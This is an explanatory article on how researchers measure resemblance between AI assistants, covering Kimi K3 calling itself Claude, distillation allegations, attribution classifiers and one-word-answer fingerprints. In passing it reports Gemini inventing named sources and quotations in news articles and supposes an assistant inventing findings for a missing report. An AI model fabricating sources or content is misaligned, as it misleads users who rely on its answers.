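# Measuring how closely different developers' AI assistants resemble one another in style and behaviour

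## What does it mean for two assistants to resemble each other?

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Kimi are AI assistants, programs that answer questions, write text and carry out tasks in conversation with a user. Although four different companies build them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, respectively), they often word and lay out their answers similarly and refuse the same requests. Researchers measure this resemblance partly because it may reveal that one company trained its assistant on another's answers. Measuring it also helps show how many distinct characters there are among the many brands of assistant.

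In July 2026 Moonshot released the model Kimi K3, and users found that it sometimes introduced itself as Claude. GenK's *Kimi K3 của Trung Quốc bất ngờ tự nhận là Claude* (2026), a story on a Vietnamese technology site, linked this to a suspicion that Moonshot had copied from Anthropic's model. Ten days later RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had stopped doing this.

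A report like that could at least show that, on some day in July, Moonshot's Kimi service produced the word "Claude" where one would expect "Kimi". That is far from enough to show that K3 writes like Claude, shares its values, or learned from it. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no good evidence for the copying claims then circulating.

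Such slips are also common. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey that put 32 prompts to each of 102 models, found that more than a third of them gave another model's name at least once. One was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which said it was ChatGPT when asked its name in Chinese, and named the Chinese company DeepSeek when asked in Chinese who had developed it. A slip is not by itself proof of copying, since Anthropic is unlikely to have copied both models in a way that shows only in Chinese.

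### How developers make and serve an assistant

Each assistant runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (Dubach, 2026) describes as values learned during training. One such model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*.

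Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights so that the model gets a little better at predicting each next token. The result is a base model, which can continue a recipe, a court judgment or an argument but has no fixed role. If someone asks who it works for, it may continue the text in several different ways.

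Post-training turns the base model into an assistant model, which answers users as a helpful assistant would. Developers show the model examples of good answers and adjust its weights to make similar answers more likely. They also have it generate its own answers, score them, and reinforce those that score well. Most of the manner that users recognise in an assistant takes shape during post-training, although it builds on what the model learned in pretraining.

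To produce an answer, the software samples: it draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the likeliest token. If the model gives each candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ the probability of drawing it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that after the words "I am" a model gives "Kimi" a score of 2, "Claude" a score of 1, and every other option a negligible probability. At temperature 1, it will output "Kimi" 73% of the time and "Claude" 27%. At 0.5, the split is 88% to 12%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the share of "Kimi" answers approaches 100%. The weights are identical in all three cases. A user who asks once at temperature 1 has a better than one in four chance of getting a screenshot with the answer "Claude", while a user who asks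 at temperature zero will see only "Kimi".

An assistant's behaviour is a probability distribution over possible answers, and a single quotation is one sample from it. A comparison of two assistants therefore has to compare their distributions.

The text before the user's question also affects the answer. Companies usually put a system prompt there, which tells the model what role to take and which the user may never see. A prompt as short as "You are Kimi, an assistant made by Moonshot AI" will often determine what the model calls itself. Developers who use the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, can generally write their own system prompt or leave it out. Without one, the model's answer to "who are you?" depends only on its training.

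That holds only if nobody else has added a prompt. The provider, the company whose computers run the model, may not be the company that trained it, and the user sees only what the provider sends back. The survey of 102 models used no system prompt and, for some questions, drew repeated samples at temperature 0.7. It left out 25 further models because every available provider was adding hidden instructions to them. The survey also mentions the risk that providers may run a compressed copy of the weights, with each number rounded to save memory. Two people who test Kimi through different providers may therefore be testing noticeably different systems.

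### Four layers of resemblance

People who call two assistants alike can have at least four different things in mind.

One way assistants can resemble each other is in style, meaning how they word and lay out their text. *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a set of training experiments published on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Asked which territories a passage mentioned, Claude Sonnet 4 began "Based on the text, here are the territories mentioned categorized by country", then set each country as a bold heading with bullet points under it. To find out what remained without the style, the experimenters had a different model rewrite Claude's answers in the voice of a caveman. The new version began "Me talk place names by country" and listed much the same places, but its style was clearly different.

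What remained after the rewriting belongs to a second layer, the choice of content: which names, examples and favourite answers an assistant chooses when many would do. Suppose a user asks for the name of a lighthouse keeper in a short story, where thousands of names would be reasonable. If two assistants both answer "Elias" nine times in ten, that similarity doesn't depend on bullet points or sentence rhythm, and it could persist even if one replied in a single word and the other in a page.

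Assistants can also resemble each other in their dispositions and values. A disposition is what an assistant tends to do in a given kind of situation, including situations it has not met before; its values are what it treats as important when it has to choose. If a user asks for the main findings of an attached report but forgot to attach it, one assistant might point out that the report is missing while another invents findings. Both replies may be friendly, well organised and full of the same stock phrases, so a comparison of style would find the two assistants similar, though most people would trust only the first.

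The last layer is the model's stated identity, which includes its name, its maker and sometimes its version. The July reports were about this layer. It is probably the easiest to change, since one line in a system prompt can do it.

Two assistants can match at one of these layers without matching at another, as one case in the LessWrong experiments shows. The experimenters took Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it briefly on Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 1,000 everyday questions, after dropping every item that named a model or a company. The Qwen model then claimed to be Claude in 40.3% of its answers to identity questions, against 4.0% for a copy trained on human answers to the same kind of questions. But when asked about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers about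 the island, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 called Taiwan's status "complex and contested".

That was a single training run and 20 questions on one area of politics, so it shows that the layers can separate in this way but not how often they do. The reverse can also happen. Two assistants may decline the same dangerous request, one in a curt sentence and the other in three apologetic paragraphs, and each may correctly give its own name.

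An assistant's "character" (or "persona", which means the same here) is the stable pattern of manner, values and dispositions it shows across conversations. The name an assistant answers to is a poor guide to its character. It presumably takes very little to make a model answer to "Claude", and its character need not change when it does, just as an actor's doesn't when he answers to "Hamlet" on stage.

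Nearly all assistants are polite, use lists often and refuse to help build a bomb, so if Kimi and Claude share these traits, we learn almost nothing about the two of them in particular. At every layer, distinctive similarity is more informative. This is the resemblance left after subtracting what is typical of assistants in general. Measuring it requires other assistants in the comparison, and many striking anecdotes about a pair of models include no third model.

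### Where a resemblance can come from

Two assistants may be distinctively alike because of inheritance, which means that a developer built one model from the other's weights or trained it on the other's outputs. They may also be alike because of convergence, which means that the developers copied nothing but drew on the same web data, used similar methods or had similar aims. It is also possible that the user was talking to the other model without knowing it.

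The most direct form of inheritance is shared weights. Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets other organisations host and modify the models, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its model Composer 2 this way. When reports of the connection came out in March 2026, Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5 and trained it further under a commercial agreement (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). A model made this way starts with all of the original's habits and loses some as training continues. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so K3 is unlikely to have been built from them.

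A developer can also train its model on another model's outputs, which requires no access to the other model's weights. In this method, called distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and notes that leading companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. That alone would make models from the same company resemble each other. Anthropic's complaint was about distillation by rivals. In February 2026 it alleged that Moonshot had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts to collect more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude.

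Anthropic based that allegation on account records, not on any likeness between the two models' answers. It traced the traffic through data attached to the requests, which it said matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If the allegation is right, Moonshot had answers from Claude, but that does not establish whether K3 picked up Claude's manner. Anthropic made the allegation almost five months before K3 appeared, and said the requests were aimed at skills such as coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning.

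Shared web data could produce some of the same effects without deliberate copying. People post their conversations with assistants and write about assistants, and that text ends up in the pretraining data for later models. Outsiders can search the text used to train OLMo-3, and the LessWrong experimenters counted 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT in it and 65,831 of DeepSeek. They also asked the 32-billion-parameter base model about its identity, before any post-training. Its answers identified it as a GPT model 25.6% of the time and as Claude 4.0% of the time.

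Those figures make an occasional "I am Claude" from another developer's model much less surprising. They also suggest that if these answers were only mistakes, "ChatGPT" should appear far more often than "Claude", so a model that consistently gives "Claude" instead still needs explaining. It may have been distilled from Claude, or its developer may have trained it not to answer "ChatGPT", the best-known mistake of this kind, without doing the same for "Claude".

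In an older example, described in a reader's comment below the survey of 102 models, some language models trained on text written before 2022 will claim to be Siri or Alexa, the famous assistants of the time, if their post-training data gave them no name. The more natural explanation is that the models learned to act as an assistant in post-training and learned what assistants are called from the web.

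Similar methods and aims could account for much of the rest. Every large developer wants an assistant that is useful, pleasant and unlikely to cause a scandal, and trains for this by rewarding answers that people (or other models standing in for people) rate highly. If raters everywhere prefer answers that open with a clear summary and refusals that are polite, assistants will come to produce both. The resemblance should be strongest in manners and caution. It is harder to see why similar training would lead two companies' assistants to produce the same lighthouse keeper, unless the name was already common in their shared data.

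Two assistants may resemble each other because one provider is secretly serving the other's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed live customer conversations through Claude and kept the responses as training data. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies. If Moonshot also sent Claude's replies to those customers, they were reading Claude's output under the Kimi name, and its likeness to Claude is not evidence of how Moonshot's own model behaves.

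Outsiders can rule this out only by running the weights on their own machines. They could not do so when the first reports about K3 came in. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted at launch that Moonshot would not release the weights until 27 July. Dubach points out that open weights are also narrower than open source, which usually includes the training code and data. Someone who downloads the weights can check what the model does without going through its maker's servers, but still has no list of its training data.

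These sources can overlap. The routing that Anthropic alleged would be both secret serving and distillation. Composer 2 started from the weights of Kimi K2.5, which sometimes introduced itself as Claude in reply to a plain "hi" in the survey of 102 models. Any traits K2.5 had acquired from Claude, by whatever route, could have passed into Composer 2 without Cursor ever sending Claude a question. Later sections cover tests that might distinguish these histories.

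## Can a classifier or another model tell which assistant wrote a text?

If two assistants wrote identically, nobody could tell which of them wrote an unsigned text. Attribution, or identifying which model or developer produced a text, is therefore a rough measure of resemblance. Researchers either train a classifier on labelled examples or ask a language model who wrote the text.

### Building a classifier

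A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into fixed categories, here one for each assistant. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, built one for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They sent all five the same prompts from UltraChat, a large collection of chat requests. This kept the classifier from scoring well by topic alone, as it could have if Claude's texts had mostly been about code and Gemini's about cooking.

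The team collected 11,000 answers from each of five assistants and labelled every answer with its source. They used 10,000 per assistant for training and 1,000 for testing. They built the classifier on an existing embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. They added a final layer that converts those numbers into one score per assistant. They then trained this layer and a small set of extra weights in the embedding model until the right assistant usually got the highest score. The classifier read only the first 512 tokens of each answer.

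The classifier was right 97.1% of the time on the held-out answers, which it can't have memorised because it had never seen them. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The team also trained a separate classifier for each pair of assistants. ChatGPT and DeepSeek were the hardest pair to tell apart, with 97.2% accuracy, and Gemini and DeepSeek were the easiest, with 99.9%.

*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) treats a text $y$ as a draw from a distribution $p_M(\cdot \mid g)$, where $M$ is the model and $g$ is everything else that affects the text, such as the prompt and the subject. A good classifier has to identify $M$ regardless of $g$, so a fair test changes $g$ between training and testing.

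Sun and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on answers to one collection of prompts could identify which model wrote answers to another. They used four smaller models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) and four prompt collections, two of them made up of real user conversations. Accuracy ranged from 88.3% to 99.1%, against 25% for guessing, so most of what the classifier learned carried over to new subjects. The differences it learned also seem to come from the models more than from the sampling settings, since a classifier could barely tell one model's answers apart when only those settings changed.

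### What gives an assistant away

To find out where the signal lies, the team altered every answer so as to remove one kind of information, then trained and tested a new classifier on the altered texts. For the five chat assistants, the results were:

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original answer | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
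| The letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with all text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation by another model | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |
| (Random guessing) | 20% |

Word choice evidently provides most of the information that identifies an assistant, because scrambling the word order lowered accuracy by only about six points. Even a very simple classifier that used only the frequency of each word and two-word phrase reached 85.5% accuracy. The phrases that helped it most were ordinary ones. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on", and used "the" and "and" less than the others did. The first token of an answer was enough to identify the assistant about half the time.

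Formatting alone also reveals a good deal about which assistant wrote a text. ChatGPT tended to bold the key point of each list item and add headings, whereas Claude wrote many answers with neither. These were 2024 models, and such habits change. Claude Sonnet 4's answer about territories, described in the previous section, still opened with "Based on the text", but by then Claude was bolding its headings.

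The result for paraphrases is harder to interpret. GPT-4o mini wrote all the paraphrases, so they should share much of their wording, yet accuracy fell by less than six points. Sun and colleagues conclude that the assistants also differ in meaning. They may, but a paraphrase usually keeps the order of the points, the number of examples and the rough length, and any of these could help a classifier. Summaries remove more of these cues, and accuracy on them was much lower but still nearly three times chance. That result is probably better evidence that assistants differ in what they choose to say.

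The models could also still be identified when they were told to write differently. Accuracy for the four smaller models fell from 96.3% to 91.4% when the prompt called for plain text without lists or bold, and to 93.0% when it set a limit of 100 words in one paragraph.

### Naming the author without any training

A trained classifier can only choose among the assistants in its training set. A large language model can also name others, since it may have learned from web text how many different assistants write.

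In November 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested whether AI models can tell which model wrote a text (*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*). They gathered 25 short stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces from each of 34 models, which 11 developers had released between September 2024 and October 2026. They then showed the texts one at a time to five recent models, which they call detectors, and asked each to name the developer, the model family (such as Claude Opus) and the exact version (such as Claude Opus 5.5). The detectors had no web access, sample texts or list of candidates.

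| Detector | Lab, for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Lab, for texts from the other eight | Lab, for all texts | Family | Exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
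| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

The overall lab figures average two very different results. For texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the three best detectors almost never named the wrong lab. For texts from the other eight labs, which include Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, even Fable 5.2 was wrong about two times in three. The figures imply that 13 of the 34 models came from the three big labs, and a different mix would have changed the average considerably. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mostly answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" whatever the text, so their scores are weak evidence about the texts.

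Claude Opus 5.5 could name the lab even for two models released after it, which suggests that a lab's writing style persists from one version to the next, at least for a while. Exact versions were much harder for recent models. Three of the 34 models came out before mid-2025, and Opus 5.5 identified the version correctly in roughly half of their texts. It never did so for the 24 models that came out in 2026. Fable 5.2 was right about 64% of the texts in the older group, but only one of 1,792 in the newer group. The detectors usually named an older model from the same lab instead, as one would expect if they learned each model's style from text posted online under its name.

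Trained classifiers don't need such text to accumulate first, but they also have difficulty telling closely related models apart. Sun and colleagues reported 59.8% accuracy in distinguishing four sizes of the same Qwen model, where guessing would give 25%. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports tests on pairs of models from the same family, where guessing would give 50%. With all its text features combined, accuracy ranged from about 61% for two small Qwen models to about 83% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Models from one company can therefore differ a good deal, so a claim that a model "writes like Claude" may need to specify the version.

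Model families remain recognisable even when the prompt contains no task. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open-weight models openings such as "Actually," or a lone punctuation mark. They left out the chat template, the markers that normally show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics just over half the time. Llama models tended to write about literature, Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions, and DeepSeek models wrote about religion more often than the others.

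A simple classifier using embeddings of these texts named the right family 80.4% of the time and the exact model 49.6% of the time. The exact-model result is more impressive relative to chance. Guessing the exact model would succeed about 6% of the time, while always answering "Qwen" would get the family right about 44% of the time, because seven of the 16 models were Qwen models. The classifier mostly confused closely related models that differed only in size.

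### The house styles

Desai and colleagues asked each detector to list the features behind its answer, with quotations. They pooled these lists into a profile of each lab, keeping only features that a detector cited often for that lab and much less often for any other. The three best detectors largely agreed on the profiles of the big three labs:

- **GPT** hedges its claims and points out gaps in the evidence where other models would fill them with specifics. It likes aphorisms, and its stories have sparse, clipped dialogue. It uses curly quotation marks and leaves out the comma before "and" in a list.
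- **Claude** treats opposing views charitably, has a dry wit and ends quietly. In stories it strings clauses together with repeated "and" or with no conjunction at all. It puts spaces around its dashes.
- **Gemini** piles up adjectives, intensifiers and stock phrases, and gives invented people the same few common names. In news articles it makes up named sources and quotations. It mixes curly and straight quotation marks.

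These profiles mix at least two of the layers from the previous section. Using a spaced dash is style, while inventing a source for a news article is closer to a disposition, and readers have far more reason to care about it.

The profiles list the features the detectors cited, but a model's explanation of its answer may leave out what actually produced it. Agreement between detectors from Anthropic and Google makes it more likely that the features are in the texts. That evidence isn't conclusive, because the detectors could have been trained on the same online commentary about how ChatGPT writes.

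### When models try to recognise their peers

Earlier tests of the same ability found much lower accuracy. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models write 100 texts each, then asked every model to pick the author of each text from a list of the ten. They ran the test once with texts of about 100 words and once with texts of about 500. Accuracy was between 10% and 11% both times, and random guessing would give 10%.

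The later results differ partly because the question was different. The list in *Know Thyself?* contained exact versions, including three from OpenAI. In the newer study, even Fable 5.2 identified the exact version only 10.7% of the time, although it had no list to choose from. The large improvement is in identifying the lab.

Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, asked only for the family. Nine models from five families answered questions in mathematics, coding, summarising, conversation, politics and ethics, and other models had to identify the family from a single answer. The researchers report that models were best at recognising their own family. On mathematics, for example, GPT models identified GPT texts with an F1 score of 0.37, well above their scores for other families. F1 combines precision $P$ (how many of the "GPT" answers were correct) with recall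 $R$ (how many of the GPT texts the identifier found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

That F1 of 0.37 is weaker than it looks, because a model that simply favoured its own name would do about as well. Suppose an identifier answered "GPT" every time, and each of the nine models supplied equally many texts. Two of the nine were GPT models, so its precision would be 2/9 and its recall 1, which gives an F1 of 4/11, or about 0.36. Choi and colleagues also found that many identifiers named their own family correctly over 90% of the time, but the same bias would produce this too.

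An assistant's writing can remain identifiable even when the assistant is given a narrow role. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large, using one system prompt that cast them all as analysts of political statements and hiding their identities. When Claude was asked afterwards which of the four had written a text, it was right 70.4% of the time, rising to 99.6% with 40 labelled examples in its prompt. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance without examples and reached only 38.7% with them.

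Dietrich also trained a small language model on the task, using labels that Claude supplied. It reached an F1 of 0.978 on 24 statements that were not in its training data. The role evidently did not remove the models' habits. GPT-5.2, for instance, almost always used the phrase "not verifiable as stated".

Claude's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 99.6% with forty examples, which can't have taught it much about language. It could probably tell the four styles apart already but was unsure which name belonged to which. Poor attribution therefore doesn't always mean that the texts are alike.

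### How trivial the cues can be

High accuracy shows that two assistants differ, but the difference may be very small. In one example from Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a story to Gemini 3 Flash. It wrote that the stylistic habits "could fit several models", but that the stray formatting, a mix of curly and straight apostrophes with trailing spaces, was much more specific to Gemini. A developer could remove that clue with a few lines of code without changing the assistant's character.

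Length can have the same effect. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked each model which of two short programs it had written. GPT-5 picked its own program over Grok 4 Fast's 81.9% of the time, which could reflect self-recognition, but always choosing the longer program would have scored 97.5%. Across 14 pairings of models, accuracy correlated strongly (0.93) with how often the model's own program was the longer one. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the shortest programs in the main comparison and was right only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance.

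The researchers then stripped out comments and type annotations, renamed the local variables and standardised the layout. The programs still worked just as well, but ten of the twelve model results they re-tested fell to chance, so the models had been relying on superficial cues. A trained classifier could still separate most of the pairs, which shows that deeper differences remained.

A prompt that asks a model who wrote a text can reveal the answer. In one study, an early version of the prompt listed the two authors' names in the same order as their programs, and most models scored between 86% and 99% from the order alone.

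On ordinary prose, the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' classifier fell by only two points when punctuation and formatting were removed, so superficial cues are often enough to identify the assistant but aren't necessary. A test of whether two assistants are alike in ways that matter should remove these cues first and then measure the remaining accuracy.

### Reading the mistakes as a measure of resemblance

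A classifier's wrong answers are more informative about resemblance than its correct ones. Researchers record both in a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true author and one column for each predicted author. The entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of model $i$'s texts that the classifier attributes to model $j$. Correct answers lie on the diagonal. If a classifier attributes 12% of Kimi's texts to Claude and 1% to Gemini, then by that classifier's measure, Kimi's writing is more like Claude's than Gemini's.

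There is some mathematics behind this. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of texts that two models produce for the same set of prompts. Their total variation distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

The total variation distance (TV) between two models' output distributions is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the models never produce the same text. If a text is equally likely to come from either model, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \mathrm{TV})$. A real classifier may do worse, so an accuracy of $A$ implies a distance of at least $2A - 1$. The distance is therefore at least 0.944 for ChatGPT and DeepSeek, given the 97.2% accuracy, and at least 0.986 for ChatGPT and Claude, given the 99.3% accuracy.

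Both numbers are close to the maximum, which shows the weakness of the measure. Suppose two assistants give identical answers, except that one puts spaces around its dashes, and every answer contains a dash. Their distance would be 1, and a classifier could tell them apart perfectly, yet most readers would call them the same assistant. A very good classifier also makes too few mistakes to provide much basis for comparison.

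Sun and colleagues got around this by leaving out one model at a time. They trained a classifier on texts from the other five, showed it texts from the omitted model, and recorded which of the five it chose. The classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's texts to ChatGPT. It attributed 76.0% of DeepSeek's texts and 55.9% of ChatGPT's to Phi-4, a Microsoft model whose training data included a lot of text written by other models.

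A different approach compares the distributions directly. Kwon and Zou sorted their models' texts by topic and calculated how far the shares of each topic differed between every two models. Their measure of similarity is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

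Here $P(x)$ is the share of one model's texts that fall under topic $x$. A similarity of 1 means that each topic made up the same share of both models' texts. The two sizes of GPT-OSS scored 0.94. Dashes and apostrophes don't affect this measure because it compares only topics, but that also means it can't reveal a shared turn of phrase. The classifier's mistakes showed a similar pattern, since it mostly confused models that differed only in size. This is reassuring because those models are known to be related.

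Consistent mistakes, however, are evidence of a difference between two models. For two pairs of models in Barkhordar and Thapa's study, every judge matched names to programs less accurately than chance, because the judges could tell the two styles apart but attached each name to the wrong one.

### When a wrong answer is only a familiar name

A confusion matrix does not show why a detector attributes a Kimi text to Claude. The text may resemble Claude's writing, or the detector may have had no exposure to Kimi's writing and tend to output "Claude" as a label.

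There is good evidence that models fall back on familiar names. In the ten-candidate test on the longer texts, 97.7% of answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. Bai and colleagues found that the models' reasoning before answering often linked good writing with GPT and Claude as the leading families. GPT-5 ruled out its own name on the grounds that OpenAI had not released GPT-5 yet.

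An identifier's familiarity with a model also depends on when the model was released. Choi and colleagues found that identifiers were right 33.8% of the time about models released before the identifiers' training data ended, and 14.9% of the time about later ones. Random guessing among five families would give 20%. The identifiers did worse than guessing on the newer models, as one would expect if they kept giving names they already knew.

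This matters most for the eight smaller labs in the November 2026 study. Desai and colleagues checked whether the detectors had cited Claude's distinctive traits when they attributed another lab's text to Claude. The detectors had cited few of these traits for most of the texts from open-weight models, so those answers were probably fallbacks. The researchers make exceptions for recent models from Moonshot, Zhipu (the maker of GLM), Alibaba, xAI and MiniMax. A later section discusses how these models resemble Claude or GPT.

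A trained classifier can have the same problem when it has to choose from a closed list. ChatGPT was the most common answer for Grok's texts in the leave-one-out test, but it was also the most common answer for Claude's and Gemini's. Much of Grok's 82.8% may therefore reflect how typical ChatGPT was of assistants at the time. One can correct for this by subtracting the average for other models that the classifier has never seen:

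$$D_{ij} = C_{ij} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} C_{kj}$$

where the sum runs over $n$ other unfamiliar models $k$. If a detector answers "Claude" for 85% of a new model's texts and for 80% of the texts of other unfamiliar models, only five points are left to explain. This is the distinctive similarity of the previous section, applied to attribution.

Another precaution is to let the detector answer "none of these". Dietrich's trained model had an "unknown" category and scored an F1 of 0.951 on it for the new statements. But the texts in that category came from only two models, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B. A classifier can learn to recognise those two without learning to recognise text from an unfamiliar model, so a proper test would use texts from models it wasn't trained on.

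## Can an assistant be recognised from a few one-word answers?

Dashes, apostrophes and length can reveal which assistant wrote a longer text, but a one-word answer has none of these cues. If a user asks an assistant to name a cheese and it answers "gouda", researchers can compare only its choice of cheese.

A one-word answer helps to identify a model if the model repeats it and most others answer differently. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 questions to 105 models, eight times each. All but one of the questions had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." "Oak" made up 95% of answers to the tree question, so it reveals very little about which model answered. But the most common answer to the smell question made up only 30%, and some models repeatedly gave unusual answers. Claude Fable 5, for example, named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit all eight times.

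Parikh's *Forty Questions* (2026) uses these habits as a fingerprint, meaning a set of responses that repeats within one model and differs between models.

### Scoring the answers

For each of 94 models, Parikh built a profile, which is simply a count of how often the model gave each answer to each question. To identify an unknown model, a tester asks it some of the same questions and calculates how probable its answers would be under each profile. For a single answer, the estimated probability is

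$$p = \frac{k + 0.1}{N + 0.1V}$$

$N$ is the number of times the model answered that question when Parikh built its profile, and $k$ is how many of those times it gave the answer being scored. $V$ is one more than the number of different answers given across all the models. A model's score is the sum of $\log p$ over all the new answers, and the model with the highest score is the predicted source.

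This is a naive Bayes classifier. It is "naive" because it treats the answers as independent for a given model, so the logarithms of their probabilities can be added. The 0.1 is a pseudocount, which acts as if every model had given every possible answer an extra 0.1 times. Without it, a single answer missing from a model's profile would have a probability of zero and rule that model out, which is much too strict when the profile holds only a handful of samples.

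Suppose that two models have each named a smell six times. Model A answered "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground) five times and "lavender" once, while model B answered "lavender" all six times. If $V$ is 10, the denominator is 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 7 for both models. One new answer from an unknown model then counts as follows:

| New answer | Probability under A | Probability under B | Difference in score |
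|---|---|---|---|
| "petrichor" | 5.1/7 = 0.729 | 0.1/7 = 0.014 | 3.9 in favour of A |
| "lavender" | 1.1/7 = 0.157 | 6.1/7 = 0.871 | 1.7 in favour of B |

The differences are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. "Petrichor" is 51 times as probable under A as under B, a difference of 3.9 nats, and "lavender" is about 5.5 times as probable under B as under A, a difference of 1.7 nats. The difference is larger for "petrichor" because B has never given that answer, whereas A has answered "lavender" once. If the unknown model gives each answer once, A is still ahead by 2.2 nats, or odds of about nine to one.

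A simpler method is to count how often the new answers match each model's most common answers, but this ignores rarer ones such as A's occasional "lavender". In Parikh's comparison, the naive Bayes score identified the right model from 40 answers 92% of the time, while counting matches did so 76% of the time. Choosing the model with the smallest Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure Kwon and Zou applied to topics, was right only 65% of the time, because one new answer per question is too little to estimate a distribution from.

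### How many answers it takes

Parikh built the profiles from six of each model's eight answers to a question and tested them on the other two, rotating which two were held out. With one answer to each of a random set of questions, the results were:

| Questions | Exact model | Model family |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 84.9% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 100.0% |

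Random guessing would find the exact model 1.1% of the time. Ten well-chosen questions, asked twice each, identified it 81% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. Parikh chose the questions twice, using a different half of the data each time, and the questions about a bird, a dessert, a landmark and a reptile were among the first ten both times.

The held-out answers came from the same collection runs as the profiles, which could have inflated the method's accuracy. To check this, Parikh queried ten of the models through a different provider under random code names. The method identified all ten with the full set of questions and eight with the best twenty.

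A system prompt makes identification harder. Parikh asked 14 models 20 questions, each question twice, and accuracy was 90% with no system prompt, 82% with "You are a helpful assistant." and 74% with "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." The prompts had a smaller effect when the models answered 31 questions four times each. Accuracy was then 100% with no system prompt, 94% with the helpful-assistant prompt and 91% with the Ava prompt.

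The hidden text that some providers add can be long. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, billed 1,247 input tokens for a one-line question to Grok 4.7 and 12 for the same question to GPT-4o. For Kimi K3 it billed 90 to 93. Models divide text into tokens differently, so these counts aren't exactly comparable, but a gap of more than a thousand tokens must be mostly added text. A profile therefore describes a model as its provider serves it, and the weights alone may behave slightly differently.

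### Checking what providers serve

Fingerprints can help check whether a provider is running the model it advertises. Parikh tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, each a single provider serving a single model. The endpoints covered 13 open-weight models, and the audit cost $7.20. At 92 of the endpoints, the answers matched the advertised model better than any of the 93 other models.

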